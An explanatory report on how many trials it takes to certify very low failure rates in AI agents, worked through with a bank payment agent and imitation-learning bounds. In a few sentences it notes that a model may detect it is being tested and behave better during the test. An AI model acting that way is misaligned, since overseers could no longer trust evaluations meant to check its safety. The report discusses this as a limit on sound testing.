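# The statistical cost of certifying very low failure rates in AI systems

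## What it means to certify a failure rate

Certifying a failure rate means showing, at a stated level of confidence, that a system fails less often than some threshold. The usual method is to run the system many times under realistic conditions and count the failures. This method comes from reliability engineering, where engineers apply it to both electrical parts and safety software, and it also applies to AI systems that act on people's behalf.

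Certifying a very low failure rate takes a lot of testing. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million uses without a failure, according to an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. By contrast, a person or program that has watched the system complete one task can often repeat that task by copying the steps. Certification needs more evidence because it has to hold across all the situations the system will meet in use, while the copy only has to work in the situation of that one task.

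### The payment agent

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, to carry out payment orders. A customer asks it to pay the plumber's March invoice, and the agent finds the invoice, reads the account number and sends the money. The bank requires that the agent send money to the wrong account less than once in a million orders.

Agents of this kind are only beginning to handle real money. Santander (2026) announced in March that it and Mastercard had completed Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent, in a pilot with preset limits. In October several of the largest US banks let outside agents view customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

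A *trial* is one use of the system under test, which the tester scores as a success or a failure. For the bank, one trial is one payment order, from the moment the agent receives it until the agent sends the money or gives up. If the agent asks which of two plumbers the customer means, the question and the reply belong to the same trial. Where a trial begins and ends is not always obvious. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, discusses a customer-support system that resolves billing disputes over several turns of conversation. Before testing it, the testers have to decide how to score a conversation that the customer abandons, and what the system may remember from one conversation to the next.

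The tester also has to define exactly which system is being tested. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for banks to describe their agents. It treats each deployment separately, as a specific version of the model with specific tools, credentials and surrounding software. The same product with read-only access in a sandbox counts as a different deployment. So if a clerk approves every payment before it is sent, the trials measure the agent and the clerk together, and a bank that later removes the clerk has no record for the agent alone. A new model version can also invalidate the old record.

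In this example, a *failure* is a payment that goes to an account other than the one the customer meant. Late payments, wrong amounts sent to the right account, and refusals to pay don't count. A bank would also care about those and would probably have to set separate thresholds for them, since an agent that refuses every order would meet the wrong-account requirement.

Measuring a failure rate also requires detecting the failures. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the procedure for judging whether one occurred, because the procedure can be wrong. If the bank relies on complaints, and customers complain about only half of the misdirected payments, the true rate is twice the measured one. Running more trials with the same scoring will not reveal the error.

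### Failure rate and operating conditions

The *failure rate* is the probability that a single trial, drawn from stated operating conditions, ends in failure. The *operating conditions* are the distribution of situations the system will meet in use. For the payment agent, this distribution covers which kinds of order arrive and how often each kind does. Software engineers call this distribution the "operational profile". They define the failure probability as the chance of failing on a demand drawn at random from the profile, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) does.

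Chance enters twice. The bank cannot predict which order will come next, and the agent may handle the same order differently on two occasions, because language models usually generate their output partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, object that safety tests concentrate on the variety of inputs and take only one or a few outputs for each. The failure rate needs both. Write P(x) for the probability that the next order is x, and q(x) for the probability that the agent misdirects the payment when it receives x. Then the failure rate p is the sum over all possible orders:

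p = Σ P(x) · q(x)

Suppose one order in 10,000 concerns a supplier who has recently changed banks, and the agent pays the old account in one of every 100 such orders but makes no other errors. Its failure rate is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or exactly one in a million, which just misses the requirement. If a second bank adopts the same agent and one in 100 of its orders concerns such a supplier, the failure rate there is one in 10,000, even though the agent hasn't changed. This is why Zhao treats reliability as a property of a system together with its users, and why a failure rate without operating conditions has no definite meaning.

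A model's failure rate on a test can differ from its failure rate in use. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the two require different calculations. A bank that replays last year's 50,000 hardest orders learns how the agent does on those orders. To work out the failure rate in use, the bank also needs to know how often such orders occur. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues more broadly that when testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, known as red-teaming, the rate they observe depends on how they provoke the model, how they score the answers and how they sample. The rate can therefore change while the model stays the same.

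Whether one in a million is a small rate depends on the volume of use. At a million orders a day,

1,000,000 orders × 1/1,000,000 failures per order = 1 expected failure a day.

The same agent would misdirect a payment about once every 2.7 years if it handled a thousand orders a day. Angell and colleagues do the daily calculation for a million queries to a language model, but their formula conflates the expected number of failures per day, which is one, with the probability of at least one failure on a given day, which is about 63%. The two differ because some days have two or three failures and about 37% have none.

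Real payment volumes are much larger than a million a day. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) counted 17.8 billion credit transfers in the euro area in the second half of 2025, or about 97 million a day. An agent that handled all of them and misdirected one in a million would send about 97 payments a day to the wrong account. If those payments were of average size, they would total about €109 million over the half-year.

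### When trials are independent

The arithmetic of testing usually assumes that trials are *independent*, meaning that once the failure rate is known, the outcome of one trial gives no further information about another. Payment orders, unlike coin tosses, are often not independent.

Suppose a company submits its payroll as 2,000 orders at once, and the agent reads all the account numbers from a single spreadsheet. All 2,000 payments will arrive if it picks the right column and go astray if it picks the wrong one. The bank's log will then show 2,000 new successes or failures, but the agent made only one decision that mattered, so the evidence is worth about one trial. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent responses can hold substantially less information than 2,000 independent trials, and that an analyst who ignores this will report more certainty than the data support.

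Trials can also be dependent for other reasons. An agent that remembers earlier orders can carry a mistake into later ones. A tester who submits one order a million times learns a great deal about q(x), but only for that order. Kaur raises a case specific to AI, in which a model detects that it is being tested and behaves one way throughout the test. All the trials then share a single cause, so running more of them does not help much.

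The standard calculation also assumes that every trial comes from the same operating conditions and that the system doesn't change during testing. Statisticians call trials that meet all of these assumptions "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. A tester has to argue that the assumptions hold for a real system.

### What the confidence level covers

A *failure-free record* is a series of trials in which the tester observed no failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls it a clean sheet. A short failure-free record does not show that an agent's failure rate is zero or close enough to it, because good and bad agents both usually produce one. An agent that misdirects one payment in a thousand, a thousand times more than the bank allows, will complete 100 independent orders without a failure about 90% of the time.

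*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the standard remedy, which is to design the test in advance so that a record without failures is enough to certify a chosen level of reliability at a chosen level of confidence. The *confidence level* is one minus the largest probability with which a system at or above the threshold could pass. At 95% confidence, an agent that really does misdirect one payment in a million, or more than one, has at most a 5% chance of passing. With p₀ for the threshold and α for the permitted chance of error, the condition is

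P(pass | p) ≤ α for every p ≥ p₀, and the confidence level is 1 − α.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues set essentially this condition for tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, where they count the agent's successes rather than failures. They also require that an agent with no chance of completing the task should pass the test after a finite number of trials. Without some such requirement, a test that no agent can pass would have a confidence level of 100%.

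The confidence level limits what manufacturers call consumer risk, where a batch that doesn't meet the customer's requirement passes the sample test. SEBoK's *Acceptance Sampling (glossary)*, an entry in a systems-engineering reference work, pairs this with producer risk, where a good batch fails. A high confidence level doesn't limit producer risk, so an agent whose failure rate is comfortably below the threshold can still have a poor chance of passing.

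A pass at 95% confidence also doesn't mean that the agent's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the threshold. Suppose 100 companies submit agents, 99 of them too unreliable and one good enough. If each unreliable agent has a 5% chance of passing, we would expect about five of them to pass. Even if the good one passes too, five of the six certified agents fail the bank's requirement, although the test's error rate is still 5%. To calculate the probability that a particular agent meets the threshold, the bank needs a *prior*, a probability distribution that states what it believed about the failure rate before testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* uses a prior, and its "confidence" means the assessor's degree of belief after seeing the successes. In this report, "confidence level" always refers to the error probability of the test.

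### Four tasks that people call testing

People use "testing" to mean at least four different tasks, and much confusion about failure rates comes from mistaking the answer to one for the answer to another.

A success can be repeated by following a *plan*, a fixed sequence of actions that has worked at least once. Santander's pilot produced one. If the order, the accounts and the software stay the same, repeating the steps should complete the same payment. But the pilot is almost no evidence of how often the agent would misdirect other payments. An agent that fails once in ten orders still has a 90% chance of completing a single order, so one success barely distinguishes it from an agent that fails once in a billion.

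**Finding one failure** means finding a particular order on which the agent sends the money to the wrong account. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls this falsification and lists it separately from estimating how probable failures are. A tester looking for a failure deliberately picks awkward orders, such as those with similarly named payees or an invoice showing two account numbers. Engineers can then use the example to fix the cause. But Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, point out that it proves only that failure is possible, and that a search that finds nothing does not yield a rate either. The bank's requirement also allows some failures, as long as they happen less than once in a million.

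Counting faults does not avoid this problem, because repairing many faults may make very little difference to the customer. In Zhao's example, engineers remove 100 faults from a program, each of which causes a failure once in 5,000 years, and this lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers the rate by 0.2 a year, ten times as much.

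**Certifying that the rate is below a threshold** produces either a certificate at a stated confidence level or no certificate. Not getting a certificate doesn't show that the rate is above the threshold. An agent may fail to get one because it is bad, because it was unlucky, or because the bank ran out of money for trials. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore let their evaluator return "unresolved". Awkward orders can count toward a certificate, but only if the tester corrects for having chosen them. One such correction is *importance sampling*, which samples failures more often than they occur in use and weights each result to compensate.

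**Estimating the rate to a given precision** gives an interval that contains the rate with a stated probability and is no wider than the tester chose beforehand. Ray and Thakkar put the requirement in terms of the success probability μ, which is one minus the failure rate. The tester must produce a lower limit L and an upper limit U such that

P(L ≤ μ ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ and U − L ≤ 2ε,

where δ is the permitted chance of error and ε the permitted margin. Either half is trivial without the other. The interval from 0 to 1 always contains μ, and a single guess is as narrow as anyone could wish.

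A bank that only has to satisfy a regulator's limit may never need the interval, but one that wants to set money aside for compensation does. An agent that misdirects 0.1 payments per million and one that misdirects 0.9 both meet the limit, but the second will cost the bank nine times as much. An estimate can sometimes also serve as a certificate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true failure probability is probably about half the limit, and derives the number of random test cases from the margin the tester allows around the estimate. If the estimate is also near half the limit, a margin of less than about half the limit keeps the whole interval below it.

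## How many failure-free trials a small failure rate requires

Suppose the bank's agent handles n independent payment orders and misdirects none of them. This record is enough to certify a failure rate below one in a million only if an agent with a failure rate at or above that level would be unlikely to match it.

An agent with failure rate p gets a single order right with probability 1 − p. The trials are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the agent gets n orders right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Worse agents are less likely to manage this. Among the agents the bank should turn away, the one most likely to slip through is therefore the one exactly at the threshold p₀. For a confidence level of 95%, its chance must be no more than 5%:

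(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p₀) ≈ 3/p₀,

because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and, for small p₀, ln(1 − p₀) is almost exactly −p₀. Over 3/p₀ orders, an agent at the threshold misdirects three payments on average, and a count that averages three comes out at zero about 5% of the time.

| Threshold | Failure-free trials needed at 95% confidence | Time at 1,000 orders a day |
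|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 300 days |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 8.2 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 29,957,322 | 82 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 299,573,226 | 820 years |
| 1 in a billion | 2,995,732,273 | 8,200 years |

Kaur gives the first four counts for tests of harmful model output, and Ray and Thakkar calculate three billion runs for a program that may fail at most once in a billion runs. High volume makes that count easier to reach. An agent that handled every credit transfer in the euro area would process three billion orders in about a month.

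The *rule of three* is the same calculation in reverse. After n failure-free trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the bank has seen 50,000 orders without a misdirected payment, the bound is 3/50,000, or about one in 17,000, which is still 60 times the rate it wants to certify.

Drug regulators have relied on this rule for a long time. Its origin is unknown, but medical authors were discussing it by 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. Regulators use the rule to cap the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial experienced. They also use it to assign a frequency to side effects that turn up only after a drug goes on sale, and the review notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. If none of the 300 patients in a trial has the side effect, the cap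 is 1% whether the true risk is one in 200 or one in 200,000. The cap depends only on the number of patients, so it is not an estimate of the risk.

Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials than lowering the failure-rate threshold. The required number of failure-free trials is n ≈ ln(1/α)/p₀, where α is the permitted chance of error and p₀ is the threshold. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a formula of this kind over the rule of three because it lets researchers choose α. The test needs 2.3/p₀ trials at 90% confidence, 4.6/p₀ at 99% and 6.9/p₀ at 99.9%. Cutting α fifty-fold, from 5% to 0.1%, slightly more than doubles the number of trials, whereas cutting p₀ fifty-fold multiplies it by fifty.

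### What a failure during the test costs

With three million trials, even a good agent may fail once. The bank can still certify it, but only after a longer test. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for any number of trials. After k failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k.

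For k = 0, this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, the equation behind the rule of three. One failure raises the number of trials required from 3/p₀ to about 4.7/p₀, two raise it to 6.3/p₀, and three to 7.8/p₀. If p₀ is one in a million, the bank needs about 1.7 million more orders after the first failure.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates such counts for AI policies that control simulated robots. To show with 90% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%, a policy that never fails needs 45 runs, one that fails once needs 77, and one that fails 100 times needs 2,275. The last policy passes despite failing in 4.4% of its runs, because 2,275 runs are enough to distinguish 4.4% from 5%. A policy only slightly better than required therefore needs a very long test to pass.

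GS and colleagues also warn against the interval most people learn first, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. It uses a normal approximation that is inaccurate near zero. After a failure-free record, the observed rate and the estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the test had proved that the agent never fails.

All these counts assume that the bank decided beforehand how many failures to allow. Suppose it plans a failure-free test of 3 million orders, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4.7 million. An agent at the threshold now has two ways to pass, which raises its total chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. A further extension to 6.3 million after a second failure raises it to about 9.4%. A bank that kept extending the test in this way would eventually certify an agent exactly at the threshold. Ray and Thakkar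 explain that the usual intervals are valid only if the tester fixed the sample size before looking at the data.

### How often a good agent fails the test

The confidence level puts no limit on producer risk, the chance that a good agent fails the test. Take an agent whose true failure rate is half the threshold. It gets through 3/p₀ trials without a failure with probability

(1 − p₀/2)^(3/p₀) ≈ e^(−1.5) ≈ 22%.

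An agent with half the failure rate the bank allows fails the test more than three times out of four. An agent with a tenth of the allowed rate passes about 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a failure rate of about 1/58 of the allowed rate.

Allowing some failures improves these odds, at the price of a longer test. For a threshold of one in a million at 95% confidence, the trade looks like this:

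| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at half the threshold | Chance of passing at a tenth of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 77% | over 99% |
| 17 | 25.5 million | 90% | over 99% |

If an agent's failure rate is a tenth of the maximum allowed, permitting one failure in the test seems worthwhile. An agent with half the maximum rate needs a test of 17 to 25 million orders to have a fair chance of passing. The bank needs at least three million orders, and a developer who plans for exactly that many is counting on the agent's failure rate being well below the maximum.

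### Estimating and comparing rates

Estimating a failure rate takes more trials than certifying that it is below a bound, because the tester has to see enough failures to measure their frequency. If the true rate is p, the observed rate over n trials has a standard error of about √(p/n), or 1/√(np) as a fraction of p, where np is the average number of failures in the test. A standard error of 10% of p therefore takes about 100 failures, or 100/p trials.

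For an agent that misdirects one payment in a million, estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes 100 million orders, about 33 times as many as the failure-free test. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10% takes about 384 million orders, because it extends about two standard errors each way.

Comparing two versions of an agent also requires many trials, for the same reason. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Certifying that one model's rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts. Detecting a halving from one in a million would take roughly 37 million orders per version. A developer could easily have enough data to certify an agent but far too little to show that the latest update made it safer.

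### Bounds that ignore how small the rate is

Some widely used formulas give much larger counts than these. The best known is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a true average exceeds the observed one by ε or more:

P(p − observed rate ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

To certify a failure rate below p₀ after a failure-free record, a tester sets ε = p₀ and the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives n ≈ 1.5/p₀². For a rate of one in a million, that is 1.5 trillion trials, 500,000 times as many as the exact calculation requires.

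Hoeffding's inequality is valid for every possible failure rate, so it has to allow for a rate of 50%, where outcomes vary most from trial to trial. An agent that fails once in a million orders produces the same outcome almost every time, but the inequality doesn't take this into account. Bounds that use the observed variation, such as the empirical Bernstein bound in Ray and Thakkar's software, reduce the number of failure-free trials required to a small multiple of 1/p₀.

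GS and colleagues used both kinds of bound in their robot experiments. In one task, a simulated robot tries to reach a goal without breaking safety limits. Over 10,000 runs without added noise, one policy failed 2.87% of the time, and the Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure rate was 3.28%. The runs also had a numerical score, to which Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply, so they used Hoeffding for the score. The average score was 21.7, and the lower bound on the true average was −278. That bound is valid but seems too loose to be useful.

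Some comparisons unavoidably require a number of runs that grows with the inverse square of the gap between success rates. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, tested when one could certify which of an AI agent's ways of recovering from an error was best. With a gap of 40 percentage points, a Hoeffding rule certified the winner 97.9% of the time after 128 runs of each option. With a gap of 6 points, it did so less than 0.1% of the time even after 512 runs of each. By that scaling, the smaller gap needs about 44 times as many runs. When both success rates are in the middle of the range, outcomes vary a lot, and no other formula would save many runs. A tester can do far better than Hoeffding when failure rates are near zero.

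### Why a cleverer analysis does not help

A better formula reduced the required number of trials from the order of 1/p₀² to the order of 1/p₀. No formula can improve on 1/p₀ scaling, at least when the trials are independent and the tester scores each one only as a success or failure. The argument for this limit compares two agents.

The first agent is perfect and never misdirects a payment. The second fails at exactly the threshold rate p₀. After n trials the second agent has a failure-free record with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ, and this record is identical to the perfect agent's. The bank has only the record to go on, so it must treat the two agents alike. Let c be the probability that it certifies an agent with such a record. Then it certifies the agent at the threshold with probability at least c(1 − p₀)ⁿ, and a confidence level of 95% requires

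c(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(c/0.05) / −ln(1 − p₀) ≈ ln(20c)/p₀.

If a perfect agent must pass every time, c is 1 and n is at least 3/p₀. If the bank accepts passing perfect agents only half the time, it still needs at least 2.3/p₀ trials. The count reaches zero only at c = 0.05, where the bank tests nothing and certifies one applicant in twenty at random, which technically still meets the 95% confidence requirement.

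Adapting the test as results come in does not reduce the number of trials needed either, because a tester who sees only successes has nothing to adapt to. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a general version for multi-step tasks, where the tester may choose at random which step to try next and when to stop. In the simplest case, with one step and one attempt, any valid method needs on average at least ln(1/α)/−ln(1 − p₀) trials to certify a perfectly safe system. At 95% confidence this is again about 3/p₀, so no valid method needs fewer trials on average than the failure-free test.

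The argument depends on the bad agent looking perfect most of the time. A tester can reduce the number of trials needed by making bad agents fail more often during the test, as importance sampling tries to do, or by using knowledge from outside the trials, such as a prior. Kaur gives an example with invented numbers, in which an expert red-team campaign draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on an ordinary benchmark where the unsafe model fails on one in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable model on one in 2,000.

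However, the evaluator has to know both the 90% and the 10%. Measuring the 90% requires a reference model that is known to be unsafe, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than the reference did. Kaur leaves open whether skilled, adaptive testing can improve on the 1/p scaling for rare harms.

### Stopping early

During the Second World War, a US Navy captain asked statisticians at Columbia University for a rule that would let him end anti-aircraft firing trials early. One of them, Abraham Wald, devised the *sequential probability ratio test* in 1943. According to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), the US authorities thought it useful enough to keep secret for a time.

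Wald's test compares two failure rates, the threshold p₀ and a lower rate p₁ at which the bank would like an agent to pass. Suppose p₁ is half of p₀. After each order, the bank calculates how many times more probable the record so far would be for an agent at p₁ than for one at p₀. A correct payment raises this ratio very slightly, by a factor of (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀). A misdirected payment multiplies it by p₁/p₀, or one half here. The bank certifies the agent if the ratio reaches 20, rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/10, and otherwise processes another order. The limit of 20 keeps the chance of certifying an agent at p₀ to at most 1 in 20, and the limit of 1/10 keeps the chance of rejecting an agent at p₁ to at most 1 in 10.

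If the threshold is one failure per million orders, an agent that never fails passes after 6 million orders, and each failure adds about 1.4 million orders to that requirement. An agent that fails four times in the first 900,000 orders is rejected. An agent whose true failure rate is half the threshold needs about 17 million orders on average, about a third fewer than the 25.5 million in the fixed test that gave it a 90% chance of passing. An agent whose true rate is at the threshold needs about 12 million on average, and the bank will probably reject it.

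This agrees fairly well with *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, which applies Wald's test to dangerous capabilities of AI models and reports up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model lacks the capability. The saving must be relative to longer fixed tests that give a good system a reasonable chance of passing, because the two-agent argument rules out a 40% saving on the failure-free test. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million still requires at least three million trials, with or without Wald's test.

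Testing can be reduced much further when less precision is needed. In one example from *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) cut the computation needed to evaluate models on a leaderboard by 80%. They could do this because they allowed a confidence interval 2.5 percentage points wide, and the benchmark had more questions than that precision requires. That width is 25,000 times the failure rate the bank wants to rule out.

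Wald's ratio also allows repeated looks at the data. If an agent's failure rate is at or above the threshold, the ratio's expected value never exceeds 1, so the chance that the ratio *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the bank checks after every order, or pauses the test and resumes it later. Statisticians now work with a broader family of such quantities, called e-values. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses them for audits in which the auditor picks new test cases based on earlier results.

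Sequential testing has practical drawbacks. An individual test can last much longer than the average, especially if the agent's true rate lies between p₁ and p₀. Planners should therefore budget for the maximum length, not the expected one, according to the US military's reliability handbook, which Wojton and colleagues quote. Wojton and colleagues also point out that sequential testing is hard to run when scoring a trial takes longer than the gap between trials. This could be a problem for the bank. If customers take three weeks to notice a missing payment and the agent handles a million orders a day, it will handle another 21 million orders before the bank learns how the first one turned out.

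### Testing for several hazards at once

Suppose a bank lists ten hazards, including payments to the wrong account, duplicate payments and leaked account details. It sets a maximum failure rate of one in a million for each and tests each at 95% confidence. An agent that fails at exactly that rate on all ten has up to a 50% chance of passing at least one test it should fail, or about 40% if the ten results are independent.

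The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With m hazards, each test gets an error of α/m, and the failure-free count becomes

n ≈ ln(m/α)/p₀.

The required number of failure-free trials is 5.3/p₀ for ten hazards and 7.6/p₀ for a hundred. The increase is modest because the number of hazards, m, appears inside the logarithm, but it stays modest only if testers can score every trial for every hazard. If each of the ten hazards needs its own kind of trial, the bank has to run ten tests of 5.3 million trials each. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive the Bonferroni correction for AI capabilities, as well as Simes's variant, which accounts for how the results rank against one another.

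Correcting for the number of conditions tested can change whether a system passes. GS and colleagues ran one policy for a simulated car 10,000 times in each of 15 combinations of track layout and noise. To pass, the upper bound on its failure rate had to be below 5%. In the easiest combination, the policy failed in 4.60% of runs. The upper bound was 5.14% after correcting for the 15 conditions, so the policy did not pass. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

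Whether the bank needs a correction depends on what it intends to claim. If it deploys the agent only when all ten tests succeed, and claims only that all ten rates are below their thresholds, 95% confidence in each test is enough, because an agent that is unsafe in even one respect has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that hazard. The correction matters when the bank makes a separate claim about each hazard, for example by publishing a list of the seven hazards whose tests the agent passed. GS and colleagues make separate claims of this kind, since they want to map the conditions in which a policy is safe to use.

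The chance of wrongly passing an agent also grows when a developer can adjust a failed agent and resubmit it. If five successive versions all have a true failure rate exactly at the threshold, and each faces a fresh test at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. To keep that chance at 5%, the bank has to divide the 5% among the attempts, so it must decide at the start how many to allow.

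## What copying a successful plan requires and what it leaves unknown

A lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million possible combinations, and a wrong one gives no hint about the right one. Someone searching for the combination needs up to a million tries, and about half a million on average, while someone who has watched the owner open the lock needs only one.

Now suppose the lock sometimes jams even when the digits are right, and nobody knows how often. Showing with 95% confidence that it jams less than once in a million openings takes about three million openings without a jam, and watching the owner doesn't reduce that number.

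The demonstration rules out 999,999 combinations, because only one could have opened the lock. But a single opening without a jam is very weak evidence that the lock is reliable, because even an unreliable lock usually opens.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), which studies how to search for correct answers when checking them is expensive, proves a similar difference with a small example. The search draws one item half the time, and that item is always correct. The other half of the draws are spread over many rarer items, each of which is correct or incorrect according to a coin toss. A handful of draws will almost certainly include the common item, and one check confirms it. But a learner that has to know which items are correct must check at least 96% of the rare ones to bring its average error below 1%, because checking some gives no information about the others.

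### What one success shows

One demonstration is enough when the situation repeats and the copier can observe and reproduce every action that mattered. The lock meets these conditions if the owner hasn't changed the combination and the copier saw all six dials.

One success is also evidence of reliability, though very weak. A plan with a success rate below 5% had less than a 5% chance of succeeding on the run the copier saw, so the copier can rule out such rates at 95% confidence. Any higher success rate remains possible, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%.

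Even this assumes that the copier would have seen a failure if one had happened, but people often see a demonstration only because it succeeded. Suppose the owner tries the lock in private until it opens, then shows a recording of the last attempt. The recording shows that the combination can work but not how often, because it would look the same whether the lock jams nine times in ten or never.

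The copier inherits the plan's failure rate without knowing what it is, and may add mistakes of its own. If the original plan fails with probability f, and the copier departs from it with probability c, the copy fails with probability at most f + c. More demonstrations can reduce c but not f, and they provide no better an estimate of f than the same number of other trials would.

### When situations vary

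Payment orders differ, so the bank's agent has to copy a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action in every situation the agent may meet. The demonstrations show only what the demonstrator did in the situations that came up.

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) calculated how many demonstrations this takes. In their setting, a task has H steps, and at each step the agent is in one of |S| situations, called states. The demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state at the same step, and the copier sees N complete demonstrations. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The copier's loss is the demonstrator's average total reward minus the copier's.

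The simplest copier repeats the demonstrator's action in every state it has seen and does something arbitrary elsewhere. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. Up to a constant factor, its average loss is at most

|S| · H² / N.

The loss comes from states that are missing from the demonstrations. A state that comes up with probability q is missing from all N runs with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, so it adds q(1 − q)ᴺ to the chance that the copier meets an unfamiliar state. This contribution is small for common states, which the copier has almost certainly seen, and for very rare states, which hardly ever come up. It is largest when q is close to 1/N, where it is about 1/(2.7N). With |S| states, the total is at most |S|/(2.7N) per step, or H|S|/(2.7N) over the whole task. The second H in the formula appears because the copier can lose its reward for all the remaining steps after one mistake.

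Suppose a payment order takes ten steps, with 1,000 possible situations at each. The bank cares only about whether the money reaches the right account, so the second H drops out. With a million demonstrations, copying adds at most 10 × 1,000/(2.7 × 1,000,000), or about 0.37%, to the failure rate. To lower this limit to one in a million, the bank would need 3.7 billion demonstrations.

That is the worst case, in which hundreds of situations each have a probability of about one in N. If all 1,000 situations are equally common at each step, the demonstrations soon cover them all, so far fewer are enough.

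| Task | For a rate of 1 in 100 | For a rate of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a fixed plan under the same conditions | 1 demonstration | 1 demonstration |
| Copy a policy, situations equally common | 6,900 demonstrations | 16,100 demonstrations |
| Copy a policy, worst case | 368,000 demonstrations | 3.7 billion demonstrations |
| Certify the failure rate | 299 failure-free trials | 3.0 million failure-free trials |

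In the first three rows, the rate is the chance that the copier departs from what the demonstrator would have done. If the plan is fixed or the situations are all common, copying takes far fewer demonstrations than certifying a rate of one in a million takes trials. But with many rare situations, guaranteeing a faithful copy in advance can take over a thousand times as many demonstrations as certification takes trials.

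Real payment orders probably include many rare situations. In the earlier example, one order in 10,000 concerned a supplier who had recently changed banks. A copier that has seen 10,000 orders still has a 37% chance of having seen none of this kind.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method can beat |S|H²/N by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This holds even if the copier can practise the task N times and ask the demonstrator what to do in every state it reaches, because it still learns nothing about the states it never visits. Some tasks are easier. They mention an earlier example, built to show how errors accumulate, in which behaviour cloning makes no errors after a single demonstration.

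A copier does better if it knows how each action changes the situation, because it can then plan how to recover from a mistake. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that this knowledge reduces H² to H^1.5, and that no method can reduce the exponent further in general. The loss still falls only as 1/N.

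Demonstrations are still far more efficient than trial and error, as with the lock. The same paper compares copying with reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its rewards but has no demonstrator. Reinforcement learning's loss is on the order of √(H³|S||A|/N), where |A| is the number of available actions. With ten steps, 1,000 states and ten actions, reducing the loss to 0.01 takes on the order of 100 billion trial-and-error runs or 10 million demonstrations.

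### Actions that cannot be copied exactly

It is possible to copy a digit on a dial exactly, but a copy of a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle or the force of a robot's grip, will always be slightly off.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. For example, an error that grew by 10% a step would be about 190 million times larger after 200 steps, while H² would be 40,000.

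The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator. The copier cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is controlling. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The copier could keep both systems stable by doing nothing, but that would not imitate the demonstrator. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrations closely makes one of the two systems unstable, and its small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing led to smaller final errors than any of the learned policies.

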